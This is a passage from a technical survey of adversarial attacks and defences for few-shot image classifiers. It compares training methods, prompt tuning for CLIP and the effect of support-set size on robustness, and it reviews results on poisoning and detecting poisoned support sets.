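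That baseline is hard to reconcile with the other papers. For ordinary adversarial training on five-shot miniImageNet, with the same budget and number of PGD steps, Goldblum and colleagues report 22.31% with prototypes, Subramanya and Pirsiavash about 31% with a linear layer, and Dong and colleagues 47.41% with prototypes. The encoders and training schedules differ, and details of the attack may too. Results for the same basic method vary by 25 points across papers, which is more than the gap between episodic and ordinary training within most of them.

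Their robust accuracy also falls unusually slowly as the budget grows, from 50.71% at 8/255 to 42.43% at 16/255, while querying's falls from 30.80% to 8.13%. A slow decline can indicate gradient masking. Later tests with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, make masking less likely, because the method still scored 47.59% at 8/255.

Those tests come from *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024), which treats the two kinds of training as complementary. It compares them using the same encoder architectures, in five-shot CIFAR-FS tasks under AutoAttack. With ResNet18, the episodic encoder scored 68.57% clean and 45.65% robust accuracy, while the ordinary one scored 66.15% and 48.81%. With the larger ResNet34, the episodic encoder scored 72.44% and 49.85%, while the ordinary one scored 69.92% and 53.61%. Episodic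 training therefore gave two to three points more clean accuracy, and ordinary training gave three to four points more robust accuracy. This fits the earlier comparisons, in which episodes usually helped clean accuracy more than the retained fraction.

Their method, RESISTANCE, trains two encoders with the same architecture side by side, one on episodes and one on all the base classes. After each step it blends their weights into a third encoder:

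θ_unified ← 0.99 · θ_unified + 0.01 · (½ θ_episodic + ½ θ_ordinary)

From the 40th epoch, it copies the blended weights back into both encoders every ten steps to keep them from drifting too far apart. To keep the encoders balanced, it also starts their attacks from a shared perturbation for each class and gives the more robust encoder a lower learning rate. At test time it uses only the blended encoder, with a logistic regression fitted to the support images.

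All the results below are for five-shot tasks with ResNet12 at ε = 8/255:

| Method | Training | miniImageNet, clean | miniImageNet, PGD | miniImageNet, AutoAttack | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | Episodic | 64.47% | 30.80% | 25.72% | 65.78% | 41.56% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | Episodic | 64.95% | 50.83% | 46.50% | 65.84% | 50.64% |
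| 2022 method of Dong and colleagues | Ordinary | 64.60% | 50.71% | 47.59% | 66.99% | 50.91% |
| RESISTANCE | Both | 68.79% | 53.84% | 50.52% | 74.83% | 58.76% |

The second and third rows are nearly equal, although only one of the two methods uses episodes. The two episodic methods are 20 points apart under PGD on miniImageNet. How the loss treats clean and perturbed images, and how training creates the perturbations, seem to matter more than whether training uses episodes.

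RESISTANCE improves on all of them, and the improvement does not come just from having two encoders. On CIFAR-FS, Dong and colleagues found that two episodic encoders reached 69.63% clean accuracy and 46.33% under AutoAttack, while two ordinary encoders reached 67.37% and 51.17%. Combining one of each raised these figures to 74.83% and 58.76%.

Training took 16.9 hours on miniImageNet, compared with 10.7 for the 2022 method. Multi-step attacks took up most of that time. Replacing them with a single gradient-sign step from a noisy starting point cut training to 5.3 hours and barely reduced accuracy, which was 68.40% clean and 50.35% under AutoAttack.

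The evidence on new kinds of images is also split. Li and colleagues trained DN4 on miniImageNet and tested it on birds, where it scored 44.21% under FGSM after episodic training and 33.87% after ordinary training. Dong and colleagues' 2022 method, trained on CIFAR-FS and tested on miniImageNet, scored 40.40% under PGD, compared with 18.81% for adversarial querying. Each group found that its preferred training transferred better, but the two groups used different baselines and different attacks.

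### Tuning the class vectors instead of the encoder

Adversarially training the whole encoder of a large vision-language model such as CLIP takes a great deal of computation. These models can use vectors computed from class names in place of prototypes. A text encoder turns a phrase like "a photo of a dog" into a vector t, and the model assigns an image with features z to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with z. If all vectors have length 1, then ‖z − t‖² = 2 − 2cos(z, t), so this is the same as choosing the nearest class vector.

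Prompt tuning replaces the hand-written words around the class name with a few learned vectors. Adversarial prompt tuning trains these vectors on perturbed images to minimize the loss under attack. Changing only the text prompt leaves the image encoder as sensitive to each pixel as before. The prompt can still make an attack less effective by moving the class vectors so that the differences between classes lie in directions where pixel changes have little effect on the features.

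Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that this robustness transfers poorly to new classes. They tuned prompts for CLIP against PGD at ε = 4/255, using some of the classes of Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. During training, the loss under attack stayed stable on the classes used for tuning but rose on the others. The gap between the loss under attack and the clean loss also widened steadily on the other classes, so the prompts were losing robustness, not just accuracy. Errors in averaging support images cannot be the cause, as in the undefended tests of CLIP.

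They attribute this to the prompts learning shortcuts, features that resist the attack on the training classes but don't help distinguish other classes. Their example has two features. In training, the positive class is centred at (1.5, 3) and the negative class at (−1.5, −3). The second feature separates the classes by twice as much as the first, so adversarial tuning relies mainly on it. In the new task, the positive class is centred at (1.5, −3) and the negative class at (−1.5, 3), so the second feature indicates the wrong class and robust accuracy falls to 0%. The example is deliberately extreme, since a real shortcut is more likely to become useless on new classes than to reverse.

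Their method, ADAPT, learns a target prompt together with a pool of decoy prompts. It is unrelated to the 2024 work on vision transformers with the same acronym. Each training step picks one decoy at random and trains it to classify the perturbed images while staying dissimilar to the hand-written prompts. Keeping the decoy away from the ordinary meaning of the class names is meant to make it learn shortcuts instead. The target prompt also learns from the perturbed images, with a penalty equal to the squared cosine similarity between its average class vector and the decoy's. The penalty is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Only the target prompt remains at test time, so classification takes no longer than with ordinary prompt tuning.

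Chen and colleagues report that, in tests on 15 datasets, ADAPT made the target prompt substantially more robust on unseen classes and outperformed earlier methods. The approach depends on the hand-written prompts capturing most of what is useful about a class. If they miss a robust feature, a decoy may learn it, and the penalty would then push the target prompt away from that feature.

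## Do better class statistics make the classifier more robust?

If error in the class means makes a few-shot classifier fragile, adding examples should raise the fraction of clean accuracy it retains under attack. When the encoder stays fixed, this fraction usually rises, but only by a few percentage points. Results conflict when the encoder changes along with the number of examples.

### One example against five without a defence

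Li and colleagues tested the undefended DN4 with one and with five examples per class. These are the accuracies under FGSM at ε = 0.003, less than one grey level, with the retained fractions they imply:

| Images | Examples per class | Clean | FGSM | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 50.57% | 22.73% | 45% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 70.39% | 16.18% | 23% |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 53.76% | 14.43% | 27% |
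| tieredImageNet | 5 | 74.11% | 23.99% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 37.55% | 4.37% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 59.93% | 9.18% | 15% |

The four extra examples raise both accuracy under attack and the retained fraction on tieredImageNet and CIFAR-100, but lower both on miniImageNet. The pattern is the same at ε = 0.01, where the retained fraction rises from 6% to 14% on tieredImageNet and from 2% to 11% on CIFAR-100, but falls from 29% to 12% on miniImageNet.

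Every row comes from a different encoder, because Li and colleagues trained on episodes with the same number of support images as the test tasks. The difference in encoders alone could explain the reversal on miniImageNet. Switching from episodic to ordinary training changed DN4's five-shot accuracy on that dataset by 18 points at the same budget, while going from one support image to five changed accuracy by less than seven.

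DN4 is also an awkward test of the hypothesis because it never computes a class mean. Going from one image per class to five increases each class's pool of patches from 441 to 2,205. The query's patches then have more good matches in the right class, but also more possible matches in every other class.

### Adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial querying gives scores well above zero under PGD, so its one-shot and five-shot results are easier to compare. Goldblum and colleagues report both for three classifiers at ε = 8/255:

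| Classifier | Images | One-shot clean | One-shot PGD | Retained | Five-shot clean | Five-shot PGD | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | miniImageNet | 33.31% | 17.69% | 53% | 52.04% | 27.99% | 54% |
| Prototypical network | CIFAR-FS | 42.33% | 26.48% | 63% | 63.53% | 40.11% | 63% |
| R2-D2 | miniImageNet | 37.91% | 20.59% | 54% | 57.87% | 31.52% | 54% |
| R2-D2 | CIFAR-FS | 52.38% | 32.33% | 62% | 69.25% | 44.80% | 65% |
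| MetaOptNet | miniImageNet | 43.74% | 18.37% | 42% | 60.71% | 28.08% | 46% |
| MetaOptNet | CIFAR-FS | 53.27% | 30.74% | 58% | 71.07% | 43.79% | 62% |

When each prototype is computed from five images instead of one, the prototypical network's accuracy under attack rises by 10 points on miniImageNet and by almost 14 on CIFAR-FS, but its retained fraction barely changes. Since an attack rarely corrects a mistake, the retained fraction is roughly the share of correctly classified queries that stay correct under attack. On miniImageNet, the attacker changes the prediction for almost half of those queries in both settings. The extra examples seem to help under attack mainly because they make the classifier more accurate overall.

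Goldblum and colleagues do not list the number of support images per training episode in their training settings, so it is unclear whether they used one encoder for both sets of results or trained a separate one for each number of examples.

Li and colleagues did train separate encoders for their defended version of DN4, and the results again conflict. With plain episodic adversarial training and FGSM at ε = 0.01, going from one example to five lowers the retained fraction from 81% to 77% on miniImageNet and from 82% to 74% on tieredImageNet, but raises it from 56% to 76% on CIFAR-100. Adding the SKL penalty during training brings the CIFAR-100 fraction to 81% with either one or five examples, so having only one example did not make the weak one-shot result there unavoidable.

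### What a constant retained fraction can hide

The retained fraction does not account for chance, so it favors one-shot classifiers, whose clean accuracy is closer to the chance level of 20%. If we subtract 20 points from both clean and adversarial accuracy, the prototypical network on CIFAR-FS keeps 29% of its above-chance accuracy with one example per class and 46% with five. The corrected fraction can be negative, however, because an attacker can push accuracy below chance, as happens on one-shot miniImageNet tasks.

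The retained fraction also depends on how strong the attack is compared with the typical margin. Consider a two-way task in which margins follow a normal distribution with an average of 1. Noise in the prototypes makes them vary more with one example (a standard deviation of 1.3) than with five (a standard deviation of 1). If an attack lowers every margin by the same amount, the accuracies are:

| Attack | One example | Retained | Five examples | Retained |
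|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | | 84% | |
| Lowers margins by 0.5 | 65% | 83% | 69% | 82% |
| Lowers margins by 2 | 22% | 28% | 16% | 19% |

Under the weaker attack, the extra examples raise accuracy but leave the retained fraction almost unchanged, much as in the results for adversarial querying. Under the stronger attack, they lower both accuracy and the retained fraction, as in the DN4 results on miniImageNet. Only queries with unusually large margins stay correctly classified under the stronger attack, and noisy prototypes produce more such queries. So a constant or falling retained fraction does not prove that error in the class means is harmless.

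The results for prototypical networks trained with adversarial querying are evidence against the larger effect in the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, where the attacker exploits the noise in the estimated mean. If that noise doubled the damage of the weaker attack in the one-shot case, from 0.5 to 1, one-shot accuracy would fall to 50%. The one-shot classifier would then retain 64% of its accuracy, compared with 82% for five examples. The networks show no gap of that size.

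### The same encoder with one and five examples

Ordinary adversarial training uses no support sets, so a single encoder can serve tasks with any number of examples. When Goldblum and colleagues used prototypes with encoders trained this way, the fraction of clean accuracy retained under attack rose from 71% with one example to 72% with five on miniImageNet, and from 75% to 77% on CIFAR-FS. But clean accuracy on miniImageNet was low, at 25.58% with one example and 31.14% with five.

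Subramanya and Pirsiavash had more accurate encoders. They tested eight of them with their linear classifier on top, under 20-step PGD at the usual budget. The retained fraction was higher with five examples than with one on all eight, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. For ResNet18 on miniImageNet, it rose from 46% to 50%. For a ninth encoder, a four-layer network tested on CIFAR-FS with ten-step PGD, it stayed at 62%.

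These clearest comparisons of one example with five support a weak form of the hypothesis. With the encoder fixed, extra examples usually protect a slightly larger share of the correctly classified queries, but the attacker still changes the prediction for about half of them.

### Moving class centres towards the base classes

Subramanya and Pirsiavash also tried to improve the class centres without adding images. They were concerned that a few support images might not represent their class well, so they shifted each centre towards similar base classes, whose means they could estimate from hundreds of images. For a support image with features z, the calibrated centre is

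μ = (z + b₁ + … + bₘ) / (m + 1)

where b₁ to bₘ are the m base-class means nearest to z. With several examples per class, they calculate a centre for each image and average the results. The classifier then assigns a query to the centre with the highest cosine similarity. As a preliminary step, they take the square root of every feature to make the distribution more nearly Gaussian.

They used m = 2, so the support image makes up one third of its centre and two base-class means make up the rest. If the two base classes stay the same, the image's deviation from its class mean shifts the centre only a third as much as usual, which cuts the resulting squared error by a factor of nine. But the centre is now biased, because most of the centre for "electric guitar" comes from other classes, perhaps including "pipe organ".

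The table compares this classifier with the linear one on the same frozen ResNet18 encoders. CUB is the collection of bird photographs.

| Images | Examples per class | Linear, clean | Linear, PGD | Calibrated, clean | Calibrated, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 42.63% | 19.56% | 44.98% | 21.38% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 61.35% | 30.63% | 61.30% | 33.41% |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 44.76% | 21.01% | 48.89% | 27.16% |
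| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 62.23% | 31.60% | 64.36% | 39.13% |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 50.47% | 27.90% | 51.38% | 30.27% |
| tieredImageNet | 5 | 68.48% | 40.30% | 68.50% | 44.64% |
| CUB | 1 | 51.93% | 27.24% | 56.42% | 32.18% |
| CUB | 5 | 69.83% | 37.06% | 71.51% | 44.33% |

The calibrated classifier is more accurate under attack in every row, by 1.8 to 7.5 points. The encoder is the same, so the gain must come from the classifier on top. Calibration may not account for all of the gain, since the two classifiers also differ in the square roots, the cosine similarity and how they obtain their weights. But Subramanya and Pirsiavash also varied m, including m = 0 (no calibration), and found the best robust accuracy at m = 2.

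The gain under attack also seems real. In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash increased the PGD steps from 20 to 200, and robust accuracy changed by less than one point. When they raised the perturbation budget to 128/255, accuracy fell to zero, as it should if the gradients are informative.

Whether calibration works by correcting error in the means is less clear. That error is largest with one example, so the correction should help most in one-shot tasks. Clean accuracy does gain more in one-shot than in five-shot tasks on all nine encoders, but accuracy under attack gains more in five-shot tasks, also on all nine. On tieredImageNet, for example, the clean gain falls from 0.91 points with one example to 0.02 with five, while the gain under PGD rises from 2.37 points to 4.34.

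Another possible explanation is that calibration makes the classifier rely on directions in feature space that are harder to attack. If two novel classes have different nearest base classes, the difference between their calibrated centres depends partly on the difference between those base classes. Adversarial training taught the encoder to keep the base classes apart under attack, so pixel changes may have less effect along these directions. This benefit would remain with five examples. A researcher could test this explanation by measuring how quickly pixel changes reduce the margin with and without calibration.

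### When more detailed statistics reduce robustness

An earlier method, distribution calibration, borrows covariances as well as means from the base classes. It uses them to define a Gaussian distribution for each novel class, draws many artificial feature vectors from it, and fits a logistic regression to them. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested it on the same robust ResNet18 encoder with miniImageNet:

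| Classifier | One-shot clean | One-shot PGD | Five-shot clean | Five-shot PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, real support features | 42.63% | 19.56% | 61.35% | 30.63% |
| Distribution calibration | 44.73% | 15.29% | 59.78% | 19.49% |
| Calibrated centres only | 44.98% | 21.38% | 61.30% | 33.41% |

In one-shot tasks, distribution calibration is about two points more accurate than the linear classifier on clean queries but about four points less accurate under attack. In five-shot tasks, it loses 11 points under attack. Statistics that improve clean accuracy can therefore make a classifier less robust.

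Subramanya and Pirsiavash suggest that the classifier becomes biased towards the artificial features, which are all clean. These features do not come from images, so they have no pixels to perturb and cannot be used in ordinary adversarial training. The covariance may also contribute, because a classifier fitted to many Gaussian samples tends to give more weight to directions in which a class varies little. For a similar reason, metrics learned for clean accuracy usually made the classifier easier to attack in the experiments on Mahalanobis distances.

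Using the support images to retrain part of the encoder also reduces robustness. In their simple-transfer experiments, Subramanya and Pirsiavash retrained the last two blocks of ResNet18 along with the linear classifier. Robust accuracy fell from 19.56% to 17.46% in one-shot tasks and from about 30.6% to 25.72% in five-shot tasks. They attribute the drop to overfitting, but it was larger with five examples than with one.

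### Anomaly detection with one to eight images

Extra normal images hardly helped Khan and Krawczyk's undefended anomaly detector under attack. They helped substantially once the defence was added, even though the DINOv2 encoder stayed fixed.

The defence has two parts. The first scores eight versions of the test image, most of them shifted by up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median score for each location. DINOv2 divides an image into a fixed grid of 14-pixel patches, so a shift disrupts a perturbation designed for that grid. The second part is a small network, adapted from the purifier in Dong and colleagues' 2022 method and trained to turn perturbed features back into clean ones. Its training data are the stored normal images, four noisy copies of each, and one copy perturbed with PGD.

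These are the AUROC scores under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, where random guessing gives 50%:

| Images | Defence | 1 stored image | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | No | 20.8% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| MVTec-AD | Yes | 65.1% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 82.6% |
| VisA | No | 21.2% | 22.6% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| VisA | Yes | 51.6% | 57.4% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| MPDD | No | 30.1% | 32.6% | 32.1% | 34.1% |
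| MPDD | Yes | 52.1% | 52.5% | 59.4% | 60.8% |

On MVTec-AD, the defended detector gains 17.5 points when the number of stored images rises from one to eight, while the undefended one gains 2.7. The defended detector uses the stored images both as reference points for comparison and as training data for the purifier. Khan and Krawczyk attribute the improvement to the purifier, and the nearly constant undefended scores support this explanation. Training the purifier on eight images while storing only one for comparison would show whether it is correct.

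The attack in the table does not take the defence into account. Khan and Krawczyk also ran an adaptive attack that computes gradients through the whole defended system, using four stored images. It lowered AUROC from 76.2% to 67.1% on MVTec-AD and from 59.4% to 55.4% on MPDD, and made little difference on VisA. It is unknown whether the improvement from one image to eight would hold under this attack.

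The detector also differs from a prototype classifier in ways that limit the comparison. It keeps every patch instead of averaging them, so a new image adds reference points without moving the old ones. It has only one class, "normal", so there are no competing prototypes whose errors could misplace a boundary.

### Prompts tuned on 1, 4 and 16 images per class

Chen and colleagues tested ADAPT, their method for tuning CLIP's text prompts, with 1, 4 and 16 images per class. They kept the adversarially trained image encoder fixed, so the additional images could change only the class vectors. Averaged over 11 datasets at ε = 4/255, the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy rose from 16.34% with hand-written prompts and no tuning to 19.04% with one image per class, 23.37% with four and 29.53% with 16.

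This shows that better class vectors can improve performance under attack without changing the image encoder. But the harmonic mean combines clean and robust accuracy, so it does not show how much of the gain is specific to the attack.

ADAPT also uses its examples differently from a prototypical network, which averages their image features. ADAPT adjusts the words around each class name until the resulting text vectors classify perturbed training images well, so extra images provide more adversarial training instead of a more precise mean. Chen and colleagues also trained for longer when they used more images. On most datasets, they tuned the prompts for up to 50 epochs with one image per class, 100 with four and 200 with 16.

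### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of examples used to compute each prototype over a wide range while keeping everything else fixed. The comparison proposed earlier would do this if, besides prototypes from the support set and means from all of a class's images, it included prototypes computed from intermediate numbers of examples. It needs only one encoder, which should be trained with ordinary adversarial training so that its weights do not favour any particular number of examples.

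Each novel class in miniImageNet has 600 images. A researcher could reserve 100 as queries and build prototypes from 1, 5, 25, 100 and 500 of the rest. The 500-image average can stand in for the unknown true class mean, because its expected squared error is only 0.2% of a one-image prototype's. The queries and the classes in each task should stay the same as the number of images per prototype changes.

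For each query, the researcher would run PGD at many budgets and record the smallest one that changes the prediction. Comparing these budgets only among queries that every version of the classifier gets right would avoid the problems with the retained fraction. If the typical smallest budget rose steeply as the number of images per class increased from one to 500, that would suggest the vulnerability comes from error in the class means. Little change would suggest it comes from the encoder. On an undefended encoder, the tested budgets would have to start well below 8/255.

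A further test could show whether the attacker exploits the noise in the prototypes. The researcher would compute one set of perturbations against the 500-image prototypes and another against the one-image prototypes, then apply both to the one-image classifier. If the second set lowered accuracy much more, the attacker would be exploiting the noise, as in the theorem.

Until someone runs this experiment, the fixed-encoder results allow only a rough guess. Going from one example to five removes 80% of the expected squared error in a mean, so further examples can remove only the remaining 20%. Over that same range, the retained fraction for the linear classifier on ResNet18 rose from 46% to 50% on miniImageNet. If it kept rising in proportion to the error removed, it would reach only about 51% with unlimited examples, and the attacker would still change the prediction for nearly half of the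 queries the classifier had classified correctly.

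## When the labelled examples themselves are perturbed

The attacks described so far perturb the query. When the attacker poisons the support set instead, the number of examples per class determines how far one image can move a prototype.

### How far one example moves the boundary

If an attacker moves one support image's features by v, the class's prototype moves by v/K, and the midpoint between it and another class's prototype moves by v/(2K).

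Suppose class A's prototype is at (1, 1) and class B's is at (3, 1), so the boundary is the line z₁ = 2. The first feature of A's queries is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the classifier gets about 2.3% of them wrong. The attacker then moves one of A's support images by 2 units, directly away from B:

| Examples per class | New prototype of A | New boundary | A's queries misclassified |
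|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | z₁ = 1.0 | 50% |
| 5 | (0.6, 1) | z₁ = 1.8 | 5.5% |

With five labelled images per class, an attacker who perturbs only one would have to move its features by 10 units to do the same damage as in the one-shot case. Moving the features of all five by 2 units in the same direction would have the same effect, because only the average shift matters.

Attacking a query takes a smaller change than attacking the labelled examples. A typical query of class A, at z₁ = 1, reaches the original boundary after moving 1 unit. However, the attacker has to perturb each query separately, whereas a displaced prototype affects all of them.

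An attacker can also poison the support set to make the classifier mislabel one particular query. *FCert* (2024) describes an attack called feature collision, which perturbs a correctly labelled image of another class until its features nearly match the query's. With one example per class, that image alone determines its class's prototype, so the query is assigned to that class. With five, the prototype also depends on the other four images, and the attack succeeds only if the query's distance to the average of those four is less than 1.25 times its distance to the prototype of its true class.

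### Perturbing a few images out of 25

*Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) measures how accuracy falls as an attacker perturbs more of the 25 support images in a five-way five-shot task. The attacker does not see the queries, so it chooses perturbations that raise the loss on the clean support images. A greedy search picks which images to perturb, adding the most damaging one each time.

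These are the miniImageNet results at ε = 8/255 for MAML, which retrains its network on the support set. They cover only tasks with clean accuracy above 55%.

| Images perturbed | Accuracy after one retraining step | Accuracy after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Random noise of the same size in ten images cost only about one point.

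Xu and colleagues also attacked prototypical networks on Omniglot's handwritten characters, and accuracy again dropped sharply as they perturbed more images. When they targeted a single class, perturbing its own examples ruined its recognition, but perturbing another class's examples hardly affected it.

The geometry of prototypes can explain this difference. If a query lies exactly on its class's prototype, its distance to that prototype is zero, so an attacker cannot move a rival prototype any closer. But if the attacker moves the class's own prototype further from the query than the nearest rival, the query is misclassified. SNAIL, a network that reads the support set as a sequence and computes no averages, was vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

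### Choosing the perturbations jointly

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, gave the attacker some labelled queries to work with. The attacker looks for perturbations δ of the support images x that maximise

L(f(x*, g(x + δ, y)), y*)

Here g is the adaptation step, which turns the support images and their labels y into a classifier for the task. The classifier f then predicts the labels y* of the attacker's own queries x*. PGD computes the gradient through both f and g and updates all the chosen support images together, so their perturbations can reinforce one another. Oldewage and colleagues tested each poisoned support set on up to 50 sets of queries that the attacker had not used.

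A "swap" attack, run for comparison, takes less computation. It perturbs queries in the usual way, to fool a classifier built from clean examples, then uses them as support images.

The target was Simple CNAPS on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that draws tasks from many image collections, with up to 500 support images per task. The attacker perturbed 20% of the examples in every class at ε = 0.05. Oldewage and colleagues describe ε as a fraction of the full pixel range, so this is about 13 grey levels. A selection of the results:

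| Images | Clean | Joint attack, attacker's queries | Joint attack, unseen queries | Swap attack, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 1.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Quick Draw sketches | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| MNIST digits | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

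Across the nine datasets that Oldewage and colleagues chart, the joint attack removed between 24% and 91% of the clean accuracy on unseen queries, and the swap attack removed between 5% and 53%. The joint attack reduced accuracy more on the attacker's own queries, so part of its effect was specific to those queries.

It is unclear which classifier Oldewage and colleagues attacked. They write that Simple CNAPS uses Euclidean distance, but Bateni and colleagues designed it around a Mahalanobis distance with a covariance estimated from the support set. Their description may be a mistake, or the experiments may have used a modified version. In the original design, a perturbed example would distort its class's estimated covariance as well as the mean.

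The v/K calculation doesn't fully cover Simple CNAPS in either case, because the model also computes scaling and shifting factors inside the encoder from the support set, so poisoned examples can change the features of every query. Oldewage and colleagues report that attacks on prototypical networks and MAML had similar outcomes, so these factors are probably not the main weakness.

Adversarial training may help. *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (2021), a workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that a form of it significantly improved robustness to both support poisoning and query attacks.

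*Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) describes an attack that plants a backdoor by imperceptibly perturbing the whole support set. The resulting model is meant to classify clean queries correctly, so checking its accuracy on them would not expose the attack.

### Transfer to other encoders

Oldewage and colleagues expected the jointly chosen perturbations to keep their advantage when used against other encoders, because these perturbations target how the classifier learns. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with half the support set perturbed at ε = 0.3. They call this budget mostly imperceptible, although by their definition it allows changes of about 77 grey levels.

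| Encoder in the attacked classifier | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used to compute the attack | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| The same one, without task-specific scaling and shifting | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| A separately trained ResNet18 | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

The joint attack lost most of its effect even when only the task-specific scaling and shifting were turned off. Against the separately trained encoder, the joint and swap attacks did about equally well. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, the joint attack transferred worse, lowering another encoder's accuracy from 45.7% to 41.8%, while the swap attack lowered it to 35.7%.

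Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations. The perturbations might fit one encoder too closely, or the two encoders might place their class boundaries differently. To reduce overfitting, they varied the clean images during the attack and randomly disabled parts of the encoder's adaptation. They also started the joint attack from ordinary adversarial images. None of these changes gave the joint attack a significant lead.

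Relabelling the attacker's support images with the target model's predictions made both attacks stronger. The joint attack then reduced the separately trained encoder's accuracy from 43.9% (clean) to 19.2%, and the swap attack reduced it to 21.4%. Relabelling requires some access to the target's predictions, but not to its weights.

Keeping the encoder secret therefore removes the joint attack's advantage, but the support set remains vulnerable. In the CIFAR-100 test, the separately trained encoder still lost at least a quarter of its accuracy to either attack, although the attacker controlled half of the support set and made large changes to it.

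### Harm from unmodified examples

An unlucky choice of ordinary photographs as support examples can lower accuracy as much as a deliberate perturbation. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (2021), Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun searched for the best and worst support sets among unaltered, correctly labelled images. For each class in a task, they set aside 400 images as possible examples and 200 as queries. The search for the worst set starts with a random support set, replaces one example at a time with whichever image lowers accuracy most, and goes through all the classes three times.

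In one CIFAR-FS task, choosing the worst picture of a snail reduced accuracy to 53.8%. Choosing the worst red pepper as well reduced it to 37%, and after the search had chosen an image for all five classes, accuracy was 2.9%. That classifier was MetaOptNet, but prototypical networks were just as sensitive:

| Images | Examples per class | Worst choice | Random choice (average) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
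| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 5.1% | 63.8% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 18.3% | 80.1% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-FS | 10 | 27.3% | 83.0% | 91.4% |
| miniImageNet | 1 | 4.7% | 53.4% | 76.5% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 9.5% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
| miniImageNet | 10 | 15.4% | 75.9% | 87.3% |

Even with ten examples per class on miniImageNet, the worst choice of examples gives accuracy below the 20% expected from guessing. Averaging protects a prototype against one odd image, or against several whose errors point in different directions, but it does not help when the search chooses all ten images so that their errors point the same way.

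These are extreme cases. A one-shot task has 400⁵, or about ten trillion, possible support sets, and the search uses the query labels to find a bad one. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples are not common, but argue that they are not flukes or labelling errors. Most of the ones they inspected looked like normal members of their class.

The experiment also helps to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the examples. In one task with novel classes, a linear classifier fitted to the features of all 400 images per class was 94.3% accurate. With the same encoder, using the worst single images as the labelled examples gave 2.9% accuracy. The features separated the classes well, so bad examples alone were enough to make the classifier fail. The queries were not perturbed, so this does not show that better examples would protect against a query attack.

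Agarwal and colleagues then tried to remove this sensitivity by training on the worst support images they could find in each episode. For MetaOptNet on CIFAR-FS, this raised worst-case accuracy on the base classes from 9.7% to 93.5% but left it at about 5% on the novel classes. The other models they trained this way showed no real improvement on novel classes either. This training used unmodified images, so it is still unknown whether encoders trained against pixel perturbations have the same sensitivity.

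They attribute the failure to classes that are too spread out relative to the gaps between them. Their supporting theorem concerns two Gaussian classes with d features and a standard deviation of σ in each feature. If the class means are roughly 2dσ or more apart, one random example per class gives low error with high probability. But this separation is sufficient rather than necessary, and the proof treats a bound on a squared distance as a bound on the distance itself. A typical example lies about σ√d from its class mean, so a separation proportional to √d should be enough. For MetaOptNet's 2,560 features, √d is about 51, so the theorem greatly overstates how far apart the classes need to be.

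### Detecting a poisoned support set

Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, look for signs of poisoning within the support set. Their attacker perturbs all five examples of one class so that the classifier stops recognising it, whichever other classes are in the task. The detector checks each class in four steps:

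1. Set one of the five images aside as a test query and keep the other four as examples.
2. Pass the four examples through a filter that removes small perturbations. The main filter is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images and their features.
3. Compute the classifier's scores for the test query twice, once with the original four examples and once with the filtered ones.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold.

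The method relies on poisoned examples resembling one another. The same group's follow-up paper, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021), reports that a prototypical network correctly classified 67.9% of the held-out images in clean miniImageNet support sets, but 99.9% in support sets poisoned with PGD. Filtering moves the four examples away from the poisoned features while the held-out image stays there, so the held-out image's scores change a lot. Filtering clean examples changes the scores little.

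The table gives the autoencoder version's AUROC for telling poisoned classes from clean ones. The PGD attack could change each pixel by at most 12/255. The CW-SGD attack has no per-pixel limit but keeps the overall perturbation small.

| Classifier | PGD, miniImageNet | PGD, CUB | CW-SGD, miniImageNet | CW-SGD, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 94.2% |
| Relation network | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.9% | 97.4% |
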